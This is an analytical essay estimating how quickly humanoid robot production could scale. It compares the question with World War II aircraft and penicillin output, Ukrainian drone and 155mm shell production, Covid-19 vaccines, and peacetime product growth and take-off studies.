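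Before the war, aircraft companies considered an order for fifty planes large. Skilled mechanics built each plane from the floor up, adjusting the parts until they fitted. From 1942 the companies moved to assembly lines with precision tools and interchangeable parts, which let them employ people with little training. *The Production Record* estimates that between 1940 and 1944 floor space grew perhaps 12-fold and the workforce 16-fold, while output by weight grew 45-fold. Most of the growth therefore came from adding people and buildings, but output per worker also nearly tripled.

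Assembly lines work best when the design stays fixed, so manufacturers pressed the government to freeze its designs. The Air Corps could not freeze them completely, because a plane for the desert needed different equipment from one for the Arctic. It compromised by letting factories build a standard model and send it to a separate modification center for extra armor, guns, radios or fuel tanks. The first center opened in January 1942. At their peak these centers employed more than 45,000 people, and Army repair depots also did much of the modification work. Fast production required this extra work, which factory output figures do not include.

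#### Car companies and Willow Run

Ford made the most ambitious attempt to build aircraft the way cars were built. At Willow Run, near Detroit, it set up a complete assembly line for the B-24 from the beginning. It started production later than most other airframe makers, had trouble adapting its methods, and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had expected. Ford partly blamed the military's design changes.

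Once the plant was working, it produced 92 million pounds of airframes in 1944, more than half of Germany's total. GlobalSecurity's *World War II* gives the plant's output as 5,476 bombers in 1944 and 1945. Ford delivered 6,791 planes during the whole war, so only about a fifth came before 1944, when American aircraft production was already close to its peak.

Car companies built a much larger share of America's aircraft engines than of its aircraft. The deliveries listed in *The Production Record* imply that Ford and General Motors' Eastern Aircraft Division built about 7% of American military aircraft. Car companies built about 346,000 of the 802,000 aircraft engines, or 43%, mostly under license from established engine makers. Pratt & Whitney, which licensed its engines widely, soon outproduced its rival Wright, which preferred to open its own branch plants.

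Todd suggests that converted car factories could make a billion robots a year. Wartime conversion worked best when a car company took over a proven engine design, which was fairly close to what it already made, and was slow when the company had to learn to build a whole new kind of machine. If a humanoid is mostly motors, batteries and electronics, as Kokotajlo thinks, converting car factories to make robots may go more like the switch to engines. If the hard part is fitting thousands of unfamiliar parts together, Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run is the better comparison.

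The end of civilian car production also made it easier for aircraft companies to find subcontractors. They had struggled to do so in 1940 and 1941, when many small suppliers preferred their regular business with the car industry to the risk of military work. After Pearl Harbor the government drastically cut civilian production, and these suppliers had little choice but to take military work. Subcontractors eventually did about 30% of the airframe work by weight.

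#### Machine tools, aluminum and money

A shortage of machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, held back almost every large aircraft manufacturer at some point between 1940 and 1943. The toolmaking industry was small and hard to expand, and America was also sending tools to Britain and Russia. The Martin aircraft plant in Omaha was supposed to have all its tools by January 1942 but had only half. The government set up a pool of common tools and assigned them to the factories, and by the end of 1942 the aircraft industry had most of the tools it needed.

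Then aluminum ran short. Robert Lovett, a senior War Department official, complained that the Navy was still using it for soda fountains and lockers. He said Ford could double its daily output of one engine if it could get enough aluminum. The government didn't have an effective system for allocating steel, copper and aluminum until the second quarter of 1943. Officials disagreed about how much of the delay in production was due to shortages. The chairman of the Aircraft Production Board blamed poor management and accused companies of hoarding.

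Experienced managers were scarce. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 five years later, and few managers had run a company that large.

Money was a much smaller problem. The aircraft program cost about $45 billion, and the value of aircraft plants rose from $114 million before the war to almost $4 billion in 1944, according to the National Defense University's *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 9*. For new products whose costs nobody could predict, the government paid the manufacturer's costs plus a fixed fee, which removed most of the financial risk of expanding. In March 1942 the War Production Board made speed of delivery its first criterion for placing contracts and dropped price as a criterion.

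### Why penicillin grew faster

Penicillin production rose 78x in 1944 because manufacturers switched from growing the mold in small vessels to growing it in industrial fermentation tanks. The National Library of Medicine confirms the switch and reports that more than twenty American companies took part. The Bangladesh Post describes a move from one-liter flasks with yields below 1% to 10,000-gallon tanks with yields of 80 to 90%, but the newspaper is not a strong source for the yields.

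A 10,000-gallon tank holds as much as about 38,000 one-liter flasks, but it does not need 38,000 times as many workers as one flask, because the mold makes the penicillin and the workers mostly manage the tank. Higher yields also increase the output of every tank already running. Together, larger tanks and higher yields can raise output a hundredfold without a hundredfold increase in labor or buildings.

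Every B-17 needed its own wings, wiring and controls, and workers had to assemble them. Boeing's Seattle plant cut the work on each plane from 35,400 hours in January 1943 to 18,600 a year later. This was an excellent result, but even halving the labor per plane only doubles what the same workforce can make. A tenfold increase that year would also have required five times the workforce, and enough engines and aluminum for ten times as many planes.

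Penicillin production also started from a tiny and uncertain base. Army records show deliveries of 352,324 vials of 100,000 units each in 1943, or about 35 billion units, which is more than HistoryNet's figure for the whole country. By the Army's count, growth in 1944 was 40x rather than 78x. Growth was already slowing during 1944. According to Time's *Science*, output in May 1944 was 100 billion units, 250 times that of a year earlier, but average monthly output in 1945 was only about six times the May 1944 level.

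A humanoid robot is much more like a bomber than like penicillin. For robot production to grow as penicillin production did, engineers would have to find a way to make robots without most of the separate parts and joints.

### Learning and costs

Wartime production also offers unusually good evidence on the experience curve. In peacetime it is hard to tell whether making more of a product lowers its cost or a falling price makes people buy more. Cumulative production and time also tend to rise together, which makes it hard to separate learning from general technical progress. During the war, the military bought what it needed with little regard to price, and production rose, levelled off and fell within a few years.

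Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used this to separate the two effects. Ford's M-20 armored car shows the idea. Monthly production peaked in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the hours of work per car kept falling. They modelled unit cost as

cost = *c* × *Z*^(−*b*) × e^(−*at*)

where *Z* is cumulative production, *t* is time in months, and *c* is a constant. The number *b* measures how strongly cost falls with experience, and *a* measures how fast it falls with time regardless of how much the factory makes. They estimated both from three sets of data:

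| Data | Fall for each doubling of cumulative production | Further fall each month | Share of the total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per unit, 152 series, mostly aircraft | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit cost of 523 military products | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Army contract prices | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and time mattered about equally. When they left time out of the model, they found a fall of 20% per doubling in the first data set, the same figure Todd uses for robots. Part of that fall would have happened anyway.

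This matters a lot for robot prices if production grows very fast, because there is less time for progress that doesn't come from producing more. In the earlier example, a thousandfold rise in cumulative production cut the price of a robot from $100,000 to about $10,000. If that rise took three years, the price would fall only to between $42,000 and $59,000, based on the wartime estimates for unit cost and contract prices. The hours of work per robot would still fall by about 90%, but labor is only part of the cost.

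These averages cover very different products, and some became cheaper much faster than others. Contractors also had limited reason to cut costs, because the government renegotiated contracts to allow only a "fair profit", typically 5 to 13%. Robot makers competing for customers might cut costs more.

It is also unclear what "experience" consisted of. Lafond and colleagues describe a long argument about Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers. An early study credited the steep fall in labor per ship to workers and organizations learning from practice. A later study with better data on equipment found that most of the improvement came from giving the yards more capital. If the later study is right, a robot company would save less from practice alone as it built more robots, and more of its cost reduction would require spending on better machinery.

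### Using wartime growth to forecast robots

Denain and Rivière compare growth for four products before and after the wartime surge in demand. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the last two are calculated from them.

| Product | Annual multiplier before | Annual multiplier after | Ratio of the multipliers | Ratio of the continuous growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 | 4.6 |
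| US tanks | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Soviet tanks | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| US synthetic rubber | about 1.0x | 4.65x | about 4.7 | undefined |

From the cases they consider most comparable, they conclude that a demand shock can accelerate production growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times. These figures are ratios of annual multipliers, not of growth rates. The annual multiplier for fighter production rose from 1.25 to 2.8, a ratio of 2.2. The continuous growth rate of production rose from 0.22 to 1.03 per year, a ratio of 4.6, and the doubling time fell from 37 months to 8. Rubber production had grown so little beforehand that a ratio of its growth rates would not be meaningful.

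The choice of ratio changes the forecast for robots. Production of robotic arms grows about 1.09x a year. If a demand shock multiplied that factor by 2.2, as with fighters, production would grow 2.4x a year. If the shock instead multiplied the continuous growth rate by 4.6, production would grow only 1.5x a year.

For humanoids, by contrast, multiplying the continuous growth rate gives far higher production than multiplying the annual growth factor. In Denain and Rivière's scenario, production is 200,000 a year and growing 2.5x a year when the shock arrives at the end of 2027. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.4 to 2.2 gives growth of 3.5x to 5.5x a year, which leads to their range of roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Multiplying the continuous growth rate by 4.6 would instead give growth of about 70x a year, and production of around 70 billion humanoids a year after three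 years.

The second answer is not credible, but that does not make the first one right. Both methods assume that an industry already growing quickly before the shock will grow even faster after it, and the wartime cases give little reason to think so. The supply of tools, aluminum, engines and managers, rather than the industry's growth rate in the 1930s, limited fighter production in 1942.

If humanoid production started at 200,000 a year and grew at the fighters' wartime rate of 2.8x a year, it would reach 4.4 million a year after three years. At the American tanks' rate of 4.47x, it would reach about 18 million, and at tenfold growth, 200 million.

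Even the wartime averages may overstate how fast an established industry could grow, because they include the start of the expansion, when growth was fastest. The 4.47x for American tanks matches the average for 1940 to 1943 in Crawford and Cook's figures, which combines years of 12x, 6.2x and 1.2x. An industry that starts at 200,000 units a year has already had its equivalent of the 12x year. Fighter production grew 2.4x in 1942, 2.2x in 1943 and 1.6x in 1944 by *The Production Record*'s count, so an average of 2.8x must also depend on the earliest part of the expansion.

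### What government control added

The war shows that a large industrial country can multiply its output of a complicated machine by a factor of 2.5 to 4.5 a year for about three years. Human managers achieved this with 1940s technology. Companies today have computers and better machine tools, and robot makers can draw on a worldwide supply chain.

The United States used government controls as well as large orders to increase war production. The War Production Board decided which programs received scarce materials, and in 1944 it reserved the whole worsted wool industry for military orders. The Army Air Forces got key technicians excused from the draft, insisted on replacing executives it thought inefficient, and took over plants when strikes threatened production. In early 1945 it sent 1,000 soldiers home on leave to work in an aluminum plant.

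A robot company with very high profit margins could get some of the same results by paying more. It could outbid carmakers for motors and hire their engineers, but it could not order the carmakers to stop making cars, or make a supplier build a factory when the supplier feared that demand would collapse. The government took on that risk during the war, and demand did collapse in 1945.

War also made it harder to expand aircraft production. Aircraft were only about a quarter of the munitions program by cost, and they competed with ships, tanks and ammunition for metals and tools. The armed forces took skilled workers out of the factories, and designs kept changing to suit different battlefields. A peacetime robot boom would avoid most of these problems, so robot production could grow faster than wartime aircraft production did. But to grow tenfold a year, robot makers would have to multiply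 their output by three times as much as combat aircraft makers did in their best year, and repeat that the next year from a base ten times as large.

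## Emergency production since 2020

Governments have tried to raise output quickly at least three times since 2020. Ukraine wanted small attack drones, the United States and Europe wanted artillery shells to send to Ukraine, and almost every country wanted Covid-19 vaccines. Drones and vaccines went from almost nothing to mass production in little more than a year, while American shell production took four years to grow 2.6-fold.

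The drone figures in the table below come from Ghauri's *Ukraine* (2026) for 2022, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) for 2023 to 2025, and TechRadar (2026) for the 2026 estimate. The shell figures are monthly rates from Altman's *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (2026), Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*, and Minadeo's *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (2025). The 2021 vaccine figure is from the World Health Organization (WHO), as reported by Devex, and the later ones are derived from the declines in WHO's *Global vaccine market report* (2024). Annual multipliers are in brackets.

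| Year | Drones made in Ukraine | US 155mm shells per month | Covid-19 vaccine doses supplied worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | | 10.8 billion |
| 2022 | 5,000 | 14,000 (February) | about 7 billion (0.7x) |
| 2023 | 800,000 (160x) | 28,000 (2x) | about 1.2 billion (0.2x) |
| 2024 | 2.2 million (2.8x) | 40,000 (1.4x) | |
| 2025 | at least 4 million (1.8x) | 40,000 (1.0x) | |
| 2026 | 5 to 6 million, estimated (1.3x to 1.5x) | 36,000 (March; 0.9x) | |

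### Ukraine's drones

Most of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target using live video from the drone's camera. Ukraine had almost no drone industry before the invasion. According to Cat Buchatskiy in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* (2026), the country had about 3,000 drones in February 2022, 99% of them imported from China as complete systems. By 2026, Ukrainian companies were assembling 99% of the country's drones.

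Ghauri's figure of 5,000 for 2022 is not an official count, so the estimate of 160x growth in 2023 is very rough. But even if the true figure for 2022 were ten times as high, production would still have grown 16x in 2023.

Ukrainian drone production is a better precedent for tenfold growth than any weapon of the Second World War. American tank and combat aircraft production slowed soon after passing 16,000 a year, which is about how many humanoids the world made in 2025. Ukrainian drone production passed that number without slowing and reached 800,000 a year. Growth then fell to 2.8x and 1.8x in the next two years. It averaged 9.3x a year from 2022 to 2025, but only 2.2x a year over the last two of those years. Kokotajlo's pattern of a very fast start followed by yearly doubling fits these drones better than it fits the aircraft he had in mind.

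### Deliveries, contracts and capacity

Ivan Havryliuk, a Ukrainian deputy defence minister, also claimed tenfold growth. He said that Ukraine's use of FPV drones against Russian forces had risen from about 20,000 a month at the beginning of 2024 to 200,000, according to Odessa Journal's *Ukraine has increased drone production tenfold*. The Georgetown Security Studies Review gives the same two numbers, but for monthly production capacity. It is unclear what the 20,000 covers, since Ukraine made an average of 67,000 drones of all types a month in 2023.

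The tenfold rise, whatever it measured, did not continue. Ukraine's armed forces received 3 million FPV drones in 2025, or 250,000 a month (Hubina, 2025, *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*). The annual total was almost two and a half times that of 2024, but the monthly rate was only 25% above the 200,000 Havryliuk had given.

Ukraine's capacity to make FPV drones is much higher than deliveries. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) says the industry can make more than 8 million a year, while Buchatskiy puts the figure at up to 5 million. The Warsaw think tank OSW (2025) estimates that a brigade uses several hundred FPV drones a month and needs about 2,500. If factories could make more and brigades were short, the limit was probably money, even though Ukraine had set aside about $18.5 billion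 for domestically made drones in 2025 and later added another $5 billion.

More foreign money arrived in 2026, and purchases jumped. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that by October the ministry's procurement agency had signed contracts for 5.5 times as many drones as by that point in 2025, and had received almost 3.7 times as many. The headline is wrong because 3.7 times is a rise of 270%, not 370%, and because the figure covers what one agency received, not what the industry made. Contracts are an even less direct measure of production, because manufacturers have yet to build some of the drones.

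These deliveries could still mean growth has sped up again. The agency supplied 2.4 million FPV drones in 2025. A 3.7-fold rise for the whole of 2026 would bring that to about 9 million, close to the planned 8 to 9 million that Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, mentions in UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). The independent analysts cited by TechRadar expect only 5 to 6 million drones of all types, including naval ones. The multiplier for 2026 could therefore be from about 1.3x to 3.7x, and it is too early to say the fast phase is over.

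### Why the world total barely moved

In their table of demand shocks, Denain and Rivière list world FPV drone production as growing 1.11x a year before the war in Ukraine and 1.32x a year after it began. This is a surprisingly small effect, given that they also say FPV production rose from artisan workshops to over 2 million a year.

The row almost certainly counts all drones, including the ones people buy for photography or fun. Their separate estimate for all drones, 16 million in 2025 with a doubling time of 33 months, works out to 1.29x a year, nearly the same as the row's 1.32x. That rate would also be very odd for FPV drones alone. If world FPV production had grown 1.32x a year since 2022, Ukraine's 3 million in 2025 would imply that the world made at least 1.3 million in 2022, a year before FPV drones appeared on the battlefield, according to the Council.

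A doubling time of 33 months implies that the world produced about 7.5 million drones of all kinds in 2022. Subtraction then gives the rest of the world's share. The Russian figure is the middle of the range that TechRadar attributes to Ukrainian intelligence. The calculation assumes that Russia made very few drones in 2022.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth over three years | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
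| Ukraine | 5,000 | 4 million | 800x | 9.3x |
| Russia | close to zero | 1.5 million | very large | very large |
| Everywhere else | 7.5 million | 10.5 million | 1.4x | 1.12x |
| World | 7.5 million | 16 million | 2.1x | 1.29x |

On these figures, Ukraine and Russia account for nearly all of the acceleration in production, which grew about as fast as before in other countries.

The growth multiplier for a total is the average of its parts' multipliers, weighted by each part's initial share of production. Ukraine made 0.07% of the world's drones in 2022, so its 800-fold growth accounted for only about 0.5 of the world's three-year multiplier of 2.1.

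These numbers are rough. TechRadar puts Chinese production at around 2 million drones a year, which is hard to reconcile with 10.5 million made outside Ukraine and Russia. Denain and Rivière probably count many cheap consumer models that other analysts leave out. If the world total is smaller, Ukraine's effect on it is larger.

The same thing could happen with robots. The world made about 50 million robots of all kinds in 2025. If humanoid production had grown tenfold from its level that year, the total would have risen by only 0.3%. Anyone forecasting tenfold growth therefore has to specify which robots they mean. The 1.32x in Denain and Rivière's table is also a poor guide to how fast production of a new kind of robot could grow.

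### Artillery shells

The 155mm shell is the standard howitzer round of NATO armies. One factory forges and machines the steel body, and another fills it with explosive and packs it. The gun crew needs a separate propelling charge to fire the shell.

The United States planned to go from 14,000 shells a month to 100,000 by October 2025, a sevenfold increase in less than four years. The Army spent $4.5 billion on production between February 2022 and September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026). Output doubled in 2023 and reached 40,000 a month in 2024, then stopped growing. In March 2026 it was 36,000, according to the Pentagon's inspector general, whose report also contains plant-by-plant figures for shell bodies. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) lists them:

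| Plant | Planned bodies per month | Made in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

The Mesquite plant cost the Army $469 million and opened in May 2024. Its operator, General Dynamics, had bought equipment for an older shell, the M107, and tried to adapt it to the longer and heavier M795. Altman reports that officials accepted the risk because they expected adapting the equipment to be quicker than getting new equipment. Almost two years after opening, the plant had not produced any shell bodies that met the specifications. The Army now plans on 20,000 a month from Mesquite, and expects other suppliers to be able to make another 9,000 by December 2028.

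The inspector general considers shell bodies the limiting factor for reaching 100,000 shells a month, according to Army Times (2026). But the plants made about 10,000 more bodies in March than the Army made finished shells, so bodies were probably not the only problem. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that propelling charges had quickly become the bottleneck, partly because they needed imported high-grade nitrocellulose. The Army resumed making at least one older type of ammunition because the newer one was delayed.

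Shell forecasts have been far too optimistic, even over short periods. In June 2025 the Army expected to reach 100,000 shells a month just a few months late and to make over a million in 2026, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). At March's rate it would make 432,000. The Army also expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but that capacity will be of little use without enough shell bodies.

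#### Europe's shells

European production seems to have grown faster, though the best-known figures mix output with plans. Portal Obronny's *Niemcy górą w wyścigu o amunicję?* (2026) reports that Armin Papperger, chief executive of the German manufacturer Rheinmetall, says the company has raised its production of artillery shells from 70,000 to 1.1 million a year. The investor site Primary Ignition's *Rheinmetall's Manufacturing Surge* (2026) gives 1.1 million a year as the production expected by 2027. If Rheinmetall meets that date, its production will have grown 1.7x a year for five years, the same rate that Denain and Rivière give for American and European shells together. Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company cut its longer-term plan from 1.5 million shells a year to about a million. The new plan is slightly below what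 Papperger said the company was already making.

Much of the delay came from building new factories. Rheinmetall built its plant at Unterlüß in 15 months, which was exceptionally fast, and opened it in August 2025. UNN's *The new Rheinmetall plant has already delivered tens of thousands* (2026) gives its expected output as 140,000 shells in 2026, with full capacity of 350,000 a year only in 2027. Diehl's new line for shell bodies, with two new forging presses, only began its pilot series in October 2026, according to Großwald's *Diehl Opens a DiNa 155mm Shell-Body Line at Röthenbach for Nammo's Round* (2026). In November 2026, more than four years into the war, France ordered an expansion from 60,000 to 150,000 shells a year, which it expects to complete by 2029, a growth rate of about 1.4x a year.

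The Council describes Ukraine's FPV drones as a response to the shortage of artillery ammunition, so drone production grew fast partly because shell production was growing slowly.

### Covid-19 vaccines

Production of COVID-19 vaccines started from zero in November 2020, so a multiplier for 2021 would mean little, because it would compare a full year with two months. By December 2021 manufacturers were making 1.59 billion doses a month. In January 2022 output fell by more than half, to 730 million doses, according to the Global Commission for Post-Pandemic Policy's *COVID-19 vaccine production, to January 31st 2022*. Chinese production alone dropped from 666 million doses to 45 million.

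So the fast phase lasted about 14 months, and it began before regulators had approved the vaccines. Pfizer spent $500 million on manufacturing before authorization, according to its *Expanding COVID-19 Manufacturing Efforts to Increase Global Vaccine Access*. If its vaccine had failed, the company would have lost most of that money. The American government took on much of this risk for other companies. *How COVID-19 vaccine supply chains emerged in the midst of a pandemic* (Bown and Bollyky, 2021) describes the government's subsidies for both vaccine plants and suppliers of key inputs. Developers also hired contract manufacturers, which already had clean rooms and trained staff, and production of six leading vaccines involved nearly 100 facilities.

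The vaccine industry was already large before the pandemic. It supplied 5.8 billion doses of all vaccines in 2019 and about 16 billion in 2021, according to PAHO's *WHO releases first data on global vaccine market since COVID-19*. That is growth of 1.7x a year, much slower than going from zero to 10.8 billion doses. Some of the growth came from faster production. Pfizer cut its batch production time from 110 days to 60, which could raise a plant's output by up to 80% if the whole process sped up equally.

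The companies then ran short of customers. December's output was equivalent to 19 billion doses a year, more than the roughly 14 billion to 16 billion needed to give everyone in the world two doses. Thomas Cueni, the head of an international drug industry group, told the South China Morning Post that production had exceeded demand since mid-2021. India's Serum Institute stopped making its vaccine when it had 200 million doses in stock, according to Fortune (2022). Many people in poor countries were still unvaccinated, but delivering and administering doses had become harder than making them.

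Robot makers would be much less likely to reach such a limit early. A few doses protect a person for a while, whereas a company might want many robots and would have to replace them as they wore out. But vaccine makers could build capacity early partly because governments had promised to buy. A robot company that builds ten times the capacity it needs today has to rely on its own forecast of demand.

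### Assembling existing parts

An FPV drone is mostly motors, propellers, a battery, a camera and electronics, which civilian drones also use. Ukraine's 800,000 drones in 2023 equalled only about 11% of estimated world drone production in 2022. Ukrainian production could therefore grow 160-fold while demand for the parts grew by roughly a tenth. This is approximate because attack drones and camera drones do not use exactly the same parts.

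Ukraine's FPV drone production also did not depend on any one plant. More than 160 Ukrainian companies make the drones, so the 3 million delivered in 2025 come to about 19,000 per company. By contrast, the Army lost 30% of its planned shell bodies when the Mesquite plant failed.

No civilian industry made large quantities of shell bodies or military propellant that the Army could buy. To make ten times as many shells, the Army needed roughly ten times as much of almost every input. Vaccines were an intermediate case. The product was new, but much of the equipment and many of the skilled workers already existed, and governments paid to expand the supply of scarce inputs while the trials were still running.

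Humanoid makers are in the same position as drone makers only while existing suppliers can provide enough parts. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world currently makes enough precision gearboxes for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if every suitable gearbox were used for one. That is 31 times production in 2025, or about one and a half tenfold increases, but only about nine times the 54,000 humanoids that makers seem likely to ship in 2026. Tenfold annual growth from the 2026 level would use up the existing supply in less than a year, and further growth would depend on how fast the gearbox makers could build new plants.

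## Growth of new products and industries in peacetime

None of the seven products in the table below grew tenfold a year for two years in a row after output passed about 10,000 units a year. In the best years after that, output mostly grew 2x to 2.5x.

The table leaves out growth from years with fewer than 10,000 units, except for satellites, because nobody has made 10,000 of those in a year. The figures are deliveries for Tesla, sales for smartphones and electric cars (including plug-in hybrids), installations for solar panels and industrial robots, and launches for Starlink, SpaceX's network of communications satellites. They are rounded from commonly cited totals, and sources differ somewhat on the early years. The smartphone figures start in 2007 and the industrial robot figures in 2009, so they may miss faster growth from a smaller base in earlier years.

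| Product | Best single year | Best three-year average | Best five-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Model T | 2.5x (1913, from 69,000 to 170,000) | 2.1x (1910–13, from 19,000) | 1.8x (1909–14, from 11,000) |
| Electric cars worldwide | 2.5x (2012, from 48,000 to 120,000) | 1.9x (2011–14, from 48,000) | 1.7x (2011–16, from 48,000) |
| Solar panels | about 2.5x (2008, from 2.5 to over 6 gigawatts) | 1.9x (2007–10, from 2.5 gigawatts) | 1.8x (2006–11, from 1.6 gigawatts) |
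| Tesla cars | 2.4x (2018, from 103,000 to 245,000) | 1.7x (2017–20, from 103,000) | 1.7x (2017–22, from 103,000) |
| Industrial robots | 2.0x (2010, from 60,000 to 120,000) | 1.4x (2009–12, from 60,000) | 1.3x (2009–14, from 60,000) |
| Smartphones | 1.7x (2010, from 172 to 297 million) | 1.6x (2009–12, from 172 million) | 1.5x (2009–14, from 172 million) |
| Starlink satellites | 6.9x (2020, from 120 to 833) | 2.4x (2019–22, from 120) | about 1.75x (2019–24, from 120) |

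Some of these best years overstate an industry's underlying growth. The doubling of industrial robot installations in 2010 was mostly a recovery, since factories had installed about 113,000 in 2008, before the financial crisis. Well over a third of the solar panels installed in 2008 went to Spain, where developers were rushing to qualify for a generous subsidy. Electric cars had a more impressive year in 2021, when sales reached 2.2 times the previous year's 3 million.

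Humanoid robot shipments seem likely to grow about 3.4x this year, from 16,000, which would be faster than anything in the table that started from a similar base.

From 2013 on, Tesla's deliveries more than doubled only in 2013 and 2018, so Todd's remark in *How quickly could robots scale up* that Tesla more than doubled its car production in many years is too generous. Tesla (2020) reported about 367,500 deliveries for 2019, 50% more than in 2018. Production then rose 40% in 2020, to 509,737, according to *2020 (Full Year) Global*. That was almost ten times the 2015 figure, according to EV Brief's *Tesla Closes 2020 with a Record Q4 and 500,000 Vehicles Delivered*, so production grew by an average of about 1.6x a year over those five years. Tesla was building factories very quickly at the time, and its Shanghai plant had made almost 1,000 cars less than a year after construction began.

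The biggest jumps usually come from comparing a product's first full year with a partial one. Apple sold 1.4 million iPhones in its 2007 financial year and 11.6 million in the next, more than 8 times as many. But the phone was on sale for only three months of the first year. Compared with the annual rate of sales in those months, about 5.6 million, growth was about 2.1x. Tesla's 2013 deliveries were 8.5 times those of 2012, but it only started delivering the Model S in June 2012. Starlink's 6.9x growth in 2020 also follows a partial year.

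### The jump at take-off

Sales of a new product often stay low for years and then rise sharply, at a point called take-off. *Will It Ever Fly?* (1997), by the marketing researchers Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis, found that American sales of long-lasting household goods rose by an average of more than 400% at take-off, or more than fivefold.

They defined take-off as the first year in which a product's percentage growth in sales crosses a threshold. The threshold is higher when the sales base is small, because a product that sells 100 units one year and 500 the next may still be a curiosity. This rule identified the right year in over 90% of their product categories.

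Golder and Tellis found that sales of 16 categories of household products introduced after the Second World War took off an average of six years after launch. By then the price had fallen to 63% of its starting level, and 1.7% of the potential market had bought the product. In a country of 50 million households, that would be 850,000 buyers. So a fivefold jump in one year, at volumes well above 10,000 units, is quite ordinary for a successful household product. This is the best peacetime evidence that humanoid sales could suddenly accelerate. Golder and Tellis also found that managers did not foresee such jumps and tended to forecast sales as a straight line.

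But the jump does not repeat. Golder and Tellis (*Growing, Growing, Gone*, 2004) followed 30 product categories further and found typical growth of 45% a year over eight years, which multiplies sales by about 20. Even if all of that growth came on top of a fivefold take-off, sales would take nine years to grow about a hundredfold, compared with two years at tenfold annual growth.

Among household goods, leisure products grew faster than time-saving products, but for a shorter time. Most humanoids now go to entertainment, performance, research and data collection, but the large forecasts assume that they will do people's work. If humanoids follow the same pattern as household goods, the market for humanoids that do people's work could grow more slowly than today's market, even if it becomes much larger.

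The cause of take-off is less clear. Price is strongly associated with it, but Golder and Tellis warn that causation could run both ways, since rising sales also let makers cut prices. Agarwal and Bayus, in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (2002), put more weight on new companies entering the market. They argue that the first versions of a product are primitive and that sales take off once competitors have improved it. Humanoids fit this account quite well, with more than 140 makers in China alone and machines that can still do little useful work. On this view, a low price would not be enough to make sales take off if the robots were still clumsy.

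### Growth rates of energy technologies

Energy has the longest records of industrial growth. In a 2009 article in *Nature*, Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh of the oil company Shell found that energy supply from new technologies in the twentieth century grew about tenfold per decade, or 1.26x a year, until it reached around 1% of the world total, and then slowed. Robot production growing tenfold a year would grow as much in one year as these technologies did in ten.

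Solar power grew faster than this rate for a while, as the table of products shows, and then fell back to it. Annual installations rose from about 30 gigawatts in 2011 to about 600 in 2024, which is roughly twentyfold, or 1.26x a year. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) assumes that solar deployment will grow 30% a year and wind 20%, and describes these rates as consistent with historical trends. Kramer and Haigh's figure lies between the two.

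A much broader test comes from Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*. They began with 5,990 national records of 130 technologies, from farming to digital goods, and kept the 1,750 that an S-curve fitted well. An S-curve starts nearly exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. They used the logistic form:

*y* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

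Here *y* is the level of adoption at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the moment when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and *k* measures steepness. While *y* is far below the ceiling, it grows by a factor of about e^*k* each year, so *k* is the early continuous growth rate. Adoption takes ln 81 / *k*, or about 4.4/*k*, years to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

The median *k* was 0.16, so half the technologies took more than 27.5 years to go from 10% to 90%. Newer technologies were faster. The most recent one, which reached the market in 2011, had a median *k* of 0.61 and took 7.2 years. Early growth of tenfold a year would require a *k* of 2.30, and going from 10% to 90% would then take 1.9 years.

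These results are easier to compare as annual multipliers:

| Source | What grew | Annual multiplier | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Will It Ever Fly?* | Household goods, take-off year only | more than 5x | |
| Golder and Tellis | Household goods, eight years of rapid growth | 1.45x | 6.2 years |
| Kramer and Haigh | New energy technologies, before slowing | 1.26x | 10 years |
| Greene and colleagues | Median of all technologies, early growth | 1.17x | 14.4 years |
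| Greene and colleagues | Newest technology, early growth | 1.84x | 3.8 years |

The rows measure different things. Golder and Tellis counted yearly sales, Kramer and Haigh counted energy supplied, and the national records include many kinds of adoption. Tankwa (2026) warns against treating stocks, annual additions and market shares as interchangeable and against trusting curves fitted to a technology's early years. An S-curve fitted to a whole history can also miss a short burst near the beginning. The S-curve results are therefore weak evidence against a single year of tenfold growth, but much stronger evidence against several such years in a row.

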